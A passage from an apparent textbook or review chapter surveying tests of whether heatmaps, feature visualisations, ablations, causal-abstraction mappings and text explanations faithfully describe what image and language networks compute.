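A heatmap method can pass a randomization test even if its output doesn't depend on the model's weights. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a common measure of similarity between two maps has their covariance in the numerator. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the measure rates them as very different. A method that output new random noise every time would therefore score very well on the test.

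Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the layers above can't either, whether trained or random, so the lake should stay dark in both heatmaps. Some networks also have connections that carry information past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the category scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a good explanation should have stayed similar too.

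They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. In their experiments on 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation was better than the gradient and integrated gradients at finding regions whose blurring lowered the score. This doesn't fully restore confidence in guided backpropagation, because in photographs with one main object, a map of outlines will often find that object, and blurring it will usually lower the score.

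Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so their similar heatmaps may both be correct. They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the first. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but marked both for a random one.

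This result is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues. Training can make a network's layers filter out baboons, and guided backpropagation then recovers only what gets through. Its pictures can therefore show what a network has learned to discard for a whole task, but they are a poor guide to why it chose one category over another.

A similar control for the rebuilt streets would be to randomise CosPlace's weights and train a new decoder on the resulting embeddings. Random networks preserve a fair amount of information about their input, so the new decoder might still recover some of a street's layout. Any part it recovered as well as the original decoder did would not be evidence of what CosPlace had learned. Running the original decoder on the random embeddings would be too easy a test to pass, because the pictures would almost certainly change.

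### Planting the evidence

Randomisation can show that a heatmap is insensitive to the network, but not which parts of the image it should have marked. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) created images for which they partly knew what a heatmap should mark. They cut out 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations of object and scene.

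One network learned to name the object in an image, and another learned to name the scene. Removing the object reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance, and slightly raised the second's from 94.0% to 95.5%. Heatmaps of the same image should therefore give the object much more weight for the first network than for the second.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was for naming scenes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. A heatmap should therefore assign the dog less importance in the second case.

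For another test, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed the network's scores. In one example, the scores moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with a total length of 31.9. The dog was still recognisable, so a heatmap that highlighted it would seriously mislead a viewer.

Yang and Kim tested six heatmap methods and one concept-based method. Some were more likely than others to give unimportant objects high credit, and the ranking of the methods changed from test to test. Unlike deletion, these tests don't require unfamiliar grey patches or a retrained substitute for the original network. But they measure only relative importance, so a method could correctly give the dog less weight for the scene network and still give it far too much.

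Arandjelović and colleagues trained a similar pair of networks for place recognition, only one of which learned to rely on parked cars. An explanation method that gave cars the same weight in both networks would fail the test.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

People often want an explanation to reveal a cue they don't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network for detecting hip fractures that based its answers on the type of scanner. To test whether explanations can expose such cues, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single category. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

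To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that category and measured how often the answer switched to it. They called a network "spurious" if the answer switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then asked three questions about each method:

- When the cue is present, does the explanation of the spurious network mark it?
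- When the cue is absent, do explanations of the spurious and normal networks differ enough to raise suspicion?
- When the cue is present, does the explanation of the normal network wrongly mark it?

Heatmaps could identify the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. When the image lacked the cue, none of the methods reliably distinguished the spurious network from the normal one. The heatmaps also marked cues that the normal network did not use.

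In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the explanation methods helped participants detect the problem with the classifier if they had not been told about possible cues. Among those who had been told, only a concept-based method helped, and only for visible cues.

The false alarms are clear evidence of unfaithful explanations, but the failure on images without the cue is harder to interpret. If an X-ray has no tag, the tag can't have contributed to the decision, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap of that decision would not show how the network responds to tags. To discover an unknown cue, someone has to examine images that contain it, and finding those images may take a large collection of explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the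 same problem and is more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

### Marking a region that the network cannot use

Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation test but fails another. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024; shorter version at IJCAI 2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a network that could not use the bottom of the image, and Grad-CAM marked that region anyway.

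The fault comes from how the method combines information. The last convolutional layer produces a set of grids $B^{(v)}$, each showing where in the image one filter responds. Grad-CAM computes a single weight $\alpha_v$ for each grid by averaging the gradient of the score over all its positions. The heatmap is then

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_v \alpha_v B^{(v)}\Big).$$

Suppose a filter's responses form a grid with two positions, 3 at the top and 5 at the bottom. The later layers use only the top, so the gradient is 2 there and 0 at the bottom. The heatmap multiplies each response by the average gradient, 1, which gives 3 and 5. It therefore marks the bottom more strongly, although changing the bottom would have no effect. A related method, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by the gradient at its own position, which gives the correct values, 6 and 0.

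For the experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified a VGG-16 by permanently setting to zero the weights through which the lower rows of the last grid reach the rest of the network. This excluded the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels. The network still classified 66.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction. They then made two sets of images with an object of the same category in the usable and the unusable part, and measured the strength of the heatmap in the unusable part relative to the whole:

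$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \text{heatmap in the unusable part} \rVert}{\lVert \text{whole heatmap} \rVert}.$$

| Method | $100\mu$, joined photographs | $100\mu$, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The correct value is zero. A uniformly bright heatmap, which contains no information about location, would score about 49, since $\sqrt{54/224} \approx 0.49$. EigenCAM did slightly worse than that.

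The result is decisive for this network because it was built so that the marked region could have no influence. How far the result applies to other networks depends on the layers after the last grid. Some classifiers, including ResNet50, average each grid and then take a weighted sum of the averages. Every position in a grid then has the same gradient, so one weight per grid is exactly right and Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM up to scale. The fault can arise when later layers treat positions differently, as they do in VGG-16.

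### Pictures of what a unit detects

A feature picture, or feature visualisation, is an image that a program optimises to make one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. The first reconstruction method also adjusts pixels, but it does so to match a given embedding. If the feature picture shows dog snouts, people often conclude that the unit detects dog snouts.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that someone with access to a network can make these pictures show almost anything, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs stays the same. The method adds a "fooling circuit" that exploits the difference between photographs and the artificial images that the program produces along the way. In outline, the unit's output becomes

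$$u(x) = n(x)\,F(x) + \big(1-n(x)\big)\,G(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image, $F$ is the unit's original response and $G$ is a response to the chosen pattern. On photographs, the unit behaves as before. The search for a feature picture starts from noise, where only $G$ counts, so it moves towards the Mona Lisa. The detector of cut texts in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* exploited explanation tests in much the same way.

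The construction proves that a unit's feature picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, so any connection between them needs evidence. There is no reason to expect a hidden Mona Lisa in an ordinary network, but the paper reports that ordinary networks process feature pictures very differently from photographs, so the concern is not just theoretical.

It also proves that feature pictures are guaranteed to be informative only for very restricted kinds of function. A linear unit, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, is a favourable case, because the image of a given length that maximises it is proportional to $w$, and $w$ completely determines the unit's behaviour. For a general network, the location of one peak does not determine the function's values elsewhere.

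The same trick would defeat the round-trip test. A place-recognition network could include a part that recognises generated street images and processes them separately from photographs. A successful round trip would then show only how the network treats generated images. No one has reason to think CosPlace contains such a part, but many of Sferrazza's rebuilt images have unusual embeddings, so it is quite possible that the network processes them somewhat differently from photographs.

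### A limit on additive explanations

So far, each failure belongs to a particular method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about methods that divide a score among the parts of an input. It rests on three assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its credits add up to the change in output from a baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.
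- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as functions made of many straight pieces. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and methods based on Shapley values satisfy the first two. The theorem concerns questions such as whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the output. It states that no rule for answering them from the credits can be guaranteed to beat random guessing across all models in the class.

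Suppose, for example, that a street's score depends only on how strongly the photograph shows a tower, from 0 to 1. In two models, the score is 0.1 at the baseline, where the tower value is 0, and 0.7 for the photograph, where it is 1. Completeness requires the tower's credit to be 0.6 in both. In the first model, the score rises steadily between these points, so making the tower slightly fainter, at 0.9, lowers the score to 0.64. In the second, the score climbs to 0.9 at a tower value of 0.8 and then falls steadily, so the same change raises the score to 0.8.

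Since the credit is 0.6 in both models, any rule that uses only the credit must answer "lower" with the same probability $r$ for both. It is then right with probability $r$ for the first model and $1-r$ for the second. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. By linearity, the argument also holds for models with more features, because adding separate functions for the river and the snow leaves the tower's credit unchanged.

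The theorem is about the worst case, so integrated gradients may still work well on the networks that people train. We can also avoid the problem in several ways. If we know that the model is linear, the credit and the baseline determine the slope. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and for very small changes it gives the right answer by definition. The most general remedy, which Bilodeau and colleagues favour, is to decide exactly what we want to know and then run the model on suitable inputs. In the example, running it once with a slightly fainter tower would answer the question.

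### A localisation network on which some methods did well

*Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini, 2025) reports better results on a task close to place recognition. The paper's network recognises positions in a simulated office from a scene graph, a map that records which objects are visible from each place. The network receives only each object's type, such as chair or painting, and turns each place into an embedding of 32 numbers. Training and search work much as they do for photographs.

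To find out what the network depended on, the researchers removed object types one at a time and measured how much worse it became at matching places. They also used four attribution methods to rank the object types by how much removing each one shifted the credit given to the other objects. They repeated the analysis three times.

Integrated gradients and the network's own attention weights agreed best with the removal test. The average rank correlations with the test, calculated from the published rankings, are 0.77 for attention, 0.50 for integrated gradients, 0.30 for a Shapley method and 0.16 for plain gradients. The published ranking for one run lists couches twice, and the second entry is counted here as computers, the missing type. These correlations are rough because each ranking covers only six types of object.

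The researchers also kept or removed individual objects in order of the credit each method gave them, and measured the effect on the similarity between embeddings. Integrated gradients did best on this test, and attention came second when the researchers selected only a few objects.

One result helps separate faithfulness from plausibility. The researchers had moved chairs and trash cans at random during training, so they expected the network to learn to give them little weight. But integrated gradients ranked trash cans first in every run, and attention ranked them third. These rankings could easily have looked like errors. However, removing trash cans harmed performance more than removing any other object type, so the rankings were closer to the network's behaviour than the researchers' expectation was.

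The agreement may come partly from the scoring. The researchers divided both the loss of performance and the shift in credit by the number of objects of each type, which tends to push the most common types, computers and chairs, towards the bottom of both rankings. The study also covers a single simulated office, and the network ranked a correct place first for only about 18% of test queries, although it ranked one in the top ten for 86%.

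The type of input may also have helped. Each object enters the network as a single labelled item, so an attribution method has no outlines to redraw, and the researchers could remove an object from the graph without leaving a grey patch. A method that identifies the right objects in this office could still fail on the pixels of a street photograph.

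## Changing the network's internal parts to test an explanation

A good reconstruction can show that an embedding contains information about snow, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers can keep the photograph the same and change the part of the network that carries the information. If the decision changes, that part made a difference to it, which is the kind of evidence Woodward's account of causes requires. If the decision stays the same, either the network did not use the information or another part carried it too.

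### Switching off parts of a scene classifier

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of test on VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each of the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer applies one learned filter across the image and produces a map of where it responds.

They began by giving the units names. For each unit $u$, they marked the positions where its response was in the top 1% of all its responses. A separate segmentation model marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. They then measured how well the unit's marks overlapped with those for each concept $c$:

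$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\text{area marked for both } u \text{ and } c}{\text{area marked for either}}.$$

Each unit took the name of the concept with the highest overlap. With overlaps below 4% excluded, the layer's units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the scene categories. Its overlap was only 9.0%, but in a different collection of photographs, a simple threshold on the unit's response separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

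Next, they set the output of chosen units to zero without retraining or otherwise changing the network. Using training photographs, they switched off one unit at a time and ranked the units by how much worse the network became at telling ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then switched off groups of the ranked units and measured the effect on other photographs.

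| Units switched off | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 most important units, the network could hardly recognise ski resorts, but it classified scenes overall almost as well as before, so the loss did not come from general damage to the network. With only those 20 units left, it still recognised most ski resorts, so the units are close to being both necessary and sufficient for this category. The same was true on average for all 365 categories. Switching off a category's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, and switching off the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

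The last row of the table shows the difference between information being present in a network and being used for a particular decision. The 492 units must carry a great deal of information about scenes, since the network can barely classify scenes without them, yet they contribute little to recognising ski resorts.

The experiment is strong evidence that these units matter, but weaker evidence about what they detect. A unit named "snow" might also respond to white walls or pale sky, and switching it off would remove those responses too. To test the name, someone could remove the snow from a photograph and check whether the unit's response falls. Forcing a unit to zero can also put later layers in a state they rarely encounter, as a grey patch does to a whole network, although the small effect on other scenes suggests that this was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The accuracies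 are averages over many photographs, so to explain why the network called one photograph a ski resort, we would have to switch units off while it processed that photograph.

### Editing an embedding

We can also edit the embedding and compare the images a decoder produces from it before and after the edit, which helps show what the edit means. We can then have the recognition system use the edited embedding to see whether its decision changes.

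Neukirch and colleagues did the first check in their experiment on indigo buntings, where they weakened one component of a classifier's features at a time. For each component, they drew five pairs of images and took the median difference at each pixel, which reduces the chance that a change comes from one unusual sample. Weakening a component worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because strengthened features were larger than any the decoder had received in training. They note that using the method reliably would require a way to detect edited features that the decoder can't handle.

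For the second check, we could give the edited features directly to the classifier's remaining stages, without using the decoder at all.

In place recognition, the second check needs only simple arithmetic. Let the lead of place $a$ over place $b$ be the squared distance from the query to $b$ minus the squared distance to $a$. If an edit adds $\delta$ to the query's embedding, the lead changes by

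$$2\,\delta\cdot(a-b).$$

In the earlier example, the query $(0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.1)$ represented a tower, a river and some snow, and $a$ led $b$ by 0.48. Reducing the tower to a quarter of its value changes the lead by $2 \times (-0.675) \times 0.8 = -1.08$, which puts $b$ ahead. Reducing the river to a quarter has no effect on the lead, though a good decoder would show most of the river disappearing. The same river edit does change the comparison with the third place, $c$, which has the tower but hardly any river: $a$ goes from leading $c$ by 0.49 to trailing it by 0.35.

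This arithmetic covers only the search, so it shows which directions in the embedding affected the choice but not which parts of the photograph produced them. A direction we call "tower" may also respond to tall trees.

In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) combined the two checks in a system called VisCoIN. They trained a classifier $g$ on the internal features of an already trained classifier $f$. $g$ computes a set of concept strengths, 256 of them for birds and cars, and scores each category with a weighted sum of these strengths. Another part of the system converts the strengths into input for a ready-made image generator, so the same concepts determine the decision of $g$ and are used to produce a picture.

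To find out what a concept means, a user can increase its strength and compare the pictures. In one example, multiplying a concept by four enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird. Parekh and colleagues then tested whether the concepts mattered:

1. They calculated how much each concept contributed to the score of the predicted category, as a fraction of the largest contribution.
2. They set every concept above a chosen threshold to zero.
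3. They generated one picture from the original concepts and another from the edited ones.
4. They ran $g$ on both pictures and recorded how far the probability of the original category fell.

The control was to remove the same number of concepts at random. The results below are medians over 1,000 test images, with a threshold of 0.1.

| Images | Fall after removing relevant concepts | Fall after removing random concepts |
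|---|---|---|
| Faces, young or old | 0.267 | 0.030 |
| Birds, 200 species | 0.251 | 0.034 |
| Cars, 196 models | 0.161 | 0.035 |

FLINT, an earlier system of the same kind, did nearly as well on faces (0.254) but worse than the random control on birds and cars. VisCoIN's results are good evidence that its relevant concepts carry information that affects both the picture and the decision about it. They are also more informative than a round-trip test on an unedited reconstruction, because the edit tests whether a particular predicted change occurs.

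But the control may be too easy to beat. Training keeps most concepts weak for any one image, so a random selection will often contain concepts that were already near zero. Removing random concepts with the same total strength would be a fairer comparison. The score also depends on how the generator's input was trained. One term in the training loss favored pictures to which $f$ gave the original label. When Parekh and colleagues increased that term's weight, faithfulness scores improved but the pictures resembled the originals less.

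Strengthening a single concept can change several things at once. For example, strengthening "eye squint" on a face also added to the beard. Also, the explanations describe $g$, which is slightly less accurate on birds than $f$ (79.4% against 80.6%) and may reach its decisions differently.

The effect of an edit on a picture also depends on the generator. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units in a network that generates pictures of churches. Doors appeared in plausible locations, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. If an edit to an embedding leaves the picture unchanged, the generator may have suppressed an unlikely combination. The edit may still change the decision, so it is worth running the search on both the edited embedding and the new picture.

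### Comparing the network with a simpler model

Switching off a unit shows that it matters, but a fuller explanation would also include how the parts work together. Causal abstraction tests such an explanation. A simple model counts as an explanation of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

Suppose we think a network recognises three places by using two variables, $T$ for a tower and $R$ for a river, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Our simple model answers $b$ if there is no tower, $a$ if there are both a tower and a river, and $c$ if there is a tower but no river. Suppose also that the network stores the variables in two units, mixed together:

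$$h_1 = T + R, \qquad h_2 = T - R.$$

We take one photograph with only a river and another with only a tower. The simple model and the network both output $b$ for the first and $c$ for the second. We then copy the value of $T$ from the second photograph into the simple model's processing of the first. Its values now indicate both a tower and a river, so it predicts $a$, which was not its output for either photograph.

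In the network, $T = (h_1+h_2)/2$ and $R = (h_1-h_2)/2$. To make the matching change, we set $T$ to 1 and leave $R$ unchanged, which changes the first photograph's units from $(1,-1)$ to $(2,0)$. We then run the later layers as usual. If they output $a$, the network passes this test.

| What we copy from the second photograph | Units afterwards | Answer, if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
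| Nothing | $(1,-1)$ | $b$ |
| Unit $h_1$ only | $(1,-1)$ | $b$ |
| Unit $h_2$ only | $(1,1)$ | $c$ |
| The tower value $T$ | $(2,0)$ | $a$ |

Copying either unit alone does not produce the predicted answer, even though the network works exactly as the simple model describes, so we first have to find the right combination of units to copy.

The explanation could also fail this test. If the later layers didn't use the tower value but instead used information about parked cars that happened to appear beside the tower, copying $T$ would leave the answer at $b$.

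Researchers call such a copying operation an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report the share for which the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the simple model, $i$ is a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the simple model. The map $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the simple model's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating its state should give the same result as making the matching change in the simple model and running that.

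They describe a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. An obvious simple model of this task works out the relation in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier found no groups of individual units that matched the two intermediate results. When they rotated the layer's coordinates, which mixes units much as the example above does, they found a match.

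Interventions can also reveal internal differences between networks whose ordinary outputs are identical. The 2026 paper *Same behavior, different mechanism* examined 30 recurrent networks that had learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. It reports that all 30 were 100% accurate, but that the number of units needed to carry the running answer varied. Using interchange interventions with a success rate above 90% as the criterion, the smallest sufficient set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

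### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation of a network can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check almost every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed the logical function XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

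A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. An explanation of the network has to specify which operations the network performs and which units perform them.

Méloux and colleagues used two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR when the rest was removed. They found 85, then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations that fitted the units' activity. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average.

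In the second strategy, they began with two candidate algorithms and looked for sets of units that passed every interchange test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, meaning that they proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The first result resembles the earlier finding that a photograph can contain several sufficient sets of pixels. Many of the 85 circuits may likewise be real alternatives inside a network with spare capacity. The second result is more troubling because interchange interventions test how the complete network responds when its internal values change.

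The number of explanations increased with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output.

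The results show that a perfect score on these tests can't establish that an explanation is unique. We can't infer from them how many explanations a place-recognition network would have, because the networks tested are all tiny compared with CosPlace and the searches covered only explanations made of logical operations. For larger image-recognition networks, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a concept's example images with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and it proposes stability guarantees as a remedy.

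### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

In the tower example, we found $T$ by adding two units and dividing by two. If we allow more complicated mappings between the network and the simple model, the test becomes easier to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the mapping, it becomes too easy to mean anything. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

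- The possible inputs can be counted, as digital images can.
- Every layer responds differently to every input, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task passes every interchange test on the network, given a suitable mapping. This result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each photograph produces its own pattern of activity, an unrestricted mapping can identify the photograph and assign it whatever values the algorithm requires. After we copy a value from another photograph, the mapping has to turn the new combination back into a pattern of activity. An unrestricted mapping can produce a pattern that makes the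 later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts, in which case the mapping does the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice, even when the network does not solve the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible mapping matched the simple model in over 80% of interchange tests on a network with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences about one person giving something to another, which the model has to complete with the recipient's name. Flexible mappings reached a 100% match on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the layer's coordinates, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

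Causal abstraction can still be useful despite these results. The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that it can be found from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. A mapping that Sutter and colleagues fitted on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names, although flexible mappings did work on new test data in other experiments. A place-recognition study could fit a mapping on streets in one district, test it in another, and include a network with random weights as a control.

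The most common reply is to allow only linear mappings. This restriction is well justified for the final embedding of a place-recognition network, because editing the embedding changes one place's lead over another linearly. For earlier layers, it rests on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found small networks that store some information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementing an algorithm relative to a suitable class of mappings. They argue that the choice of class should depend on what we want from the explanation, especially whether it helps us to predict and generalise.

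Even linear mappings can produce false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear mapping can combine it with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Copying the combined value then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

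The same thing could happen with places. Suppose a layer contains a tower value, and the network answers $a$ whenever that value is above 0.6. We add a unit that is not connected to the output and is 1 for a snowy photograph and −1 for a snowless one. Two photographs have the same tower value, 0.9, but only the first is snowy. If we copy the value along the direction halfway between "snow" and "tower" from the second photograph to the first, the first photograph's snow value falls from 1 to 0 and its tower value falls from 0.9 to −0.1. The answer changes to $b$ because the copying lowered the tower value, but it looks as if removing the snow changed the decision.

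Sutter, Yao and colleagues found false features of this kind in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Their mappings were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing intervention tests is necessary for a feature to be faithful, but not sufficient. Testing on new streets might not expose the false snow feature, since the same copying operation could work there too. Changing only the snow unit would expose it, because the answer would stay the same. In a real network, the two directions may be hard to separate, and researchers don't know in advance which units are unconnected to the answer.

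Another reply is to accept that a network can have several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. If an explanation is meant to help predict or control a network, two that do so equally well may both be acceptable. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each part of the network. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

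We can reasonably accept several explanations when they predict the same results for every change that matters to us. An engineer may not care whether a network combines the tower and the river in one layer or the next. But if one explanation attributes the network's answer to the tower and another to the parked cars, they predict different answers once the cars have gone. The engineer can find out which is right by changing the network's internal values for the cars and the tower separately.

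## When the explanation is in words

Written explanations seem to avoid one of the main weaknesses of reconstructions. A picture of a street can show a tower and a river, but only words can specify that the tower decided the match and the river didn't. Such an explanation still has to be checked, and several research groups have tried to do this by using a second model to turn the words back into an image, or into numbers inside the network. They then measure how close the result is to the original.

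### From an image to a sentence and back

Most systems that write explanations learn from human-written ones, the approach that Jacovi and Goldberg gave as an example of plausibility without faithfulness. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, tried to tie the explanation to the network instead. They studied a classifier of chest X-rays, which can report several diagnoses for one image. Their training procedure has four steps:

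1. For each diagnosis that the classifier reports, a language model produces an explanation in the form of a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers.
2. An image generator turns the sentence embedding into an artificial X-ray.
3. The classifier processes the artificial X-ray. One penalty compares its internal features for the artificial X-rays, averaged over all the diagnoses, with its features for the original.
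4. Another penalty applies if the classifier does not give the artificial X-ray the diagnosis that the sentence was meant to explain.

A further penalty keeps the explanations similar to a small collection of real ones, with as few as five clinicians' sentences per diagnosis.

Steps 3 and 4 are versions of the strict and looser round-trip tests, used as training targets. With both penalties, the explanations agreed somewhat better with the medical findings that the classifier itself had predicted, and the agreement score rose from 7.6 to 9.4 out of 100.

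Rio-Torto and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They used another model to locate the part of the X-ray that each explanation described, covered that part, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. It changed in 91.5% of cases with the two round-trip penalties and in 92.0% without them, so the penalties made no real difference here. A system trained entirely on clinicians' explanations, the kind that Rio-Torto and colleagues consider plausible but unfaithful, did better, at 97.6%. The comparison is not exact, because this system explained a different classifier, which had trained alongside it. Covering random regions of the same size would show how much of these high figures is due to the explanations.

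During training, the image generator receives the sentence embedding, not the sentence itself, which a decoder writes afterwards. The embedding could therefore carry details to the generator that never appear in the sentence. One test would be to convert the finished sentence back into an embedding, generate the X-ray from that, and measure how much worse the match becomes.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, address a different problem, which is that a description of a whole photograph tends to mention whatever is prominent, whether or not the classifier used it. For a photograph that a classifier had labelled "cat", an earlier method produced the explanation "cushions", while their method, TEXTER, produced "whisker spots".

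TEXTER first uses integrated gradients to find the six internal units that contributed most to the label. It then optimises a feature picture to make those units respond strongly. A trained linear map converts the classifier's features for this picture into the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, and TEXTER outputs the closest phrases from a list of 130. For some classifiers it also needs a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses the features as a combination of a few active units.

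Yamauchi and colleagues checked the feature pictures by feeding them back to the classifiers. ResNet-50 gave the original label to 92% of the pictures made without the sparse autoencoder. A vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, gave the original label to only 11% of the pictures made without the autoencoder but to 99% of those made with it. Although the label almost always matched with the autoencoder, the transformer's full set of scores for a picture had a similarity of only 0.44 to its scores for the photograph.

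This check is again the looser round-trip test, and it tests the picture but not the phrase. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) objects that such pictures may contain elements that played no direct part in the decision, and proposes measuring influence on the prediction directly. TEXTER is also limited by its list of phrases. A language model wrote 100 of the 130 from the category's name alone, so "whisker spots" could be on the list for any cat, however the classifier recognised it. If the classifier relied on a watermark that no phrase mentions, TEXTER would have to output a different phrase.

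### Describing the inside of a language model

The most ambitious round trip through text is designed to explain language models. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word at each layer. An activation is like a place-recognition embedding, except that the model performs many more steps of computation on it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built their system from two modified copies of the model they wanted to explain. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and outputs an estimate $\hat h(z)$ of the activation. Training tries to minimise the average of

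$$\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2.$$

Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce its errors. It improves the verbaliser by trial and error, making it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance recovered,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

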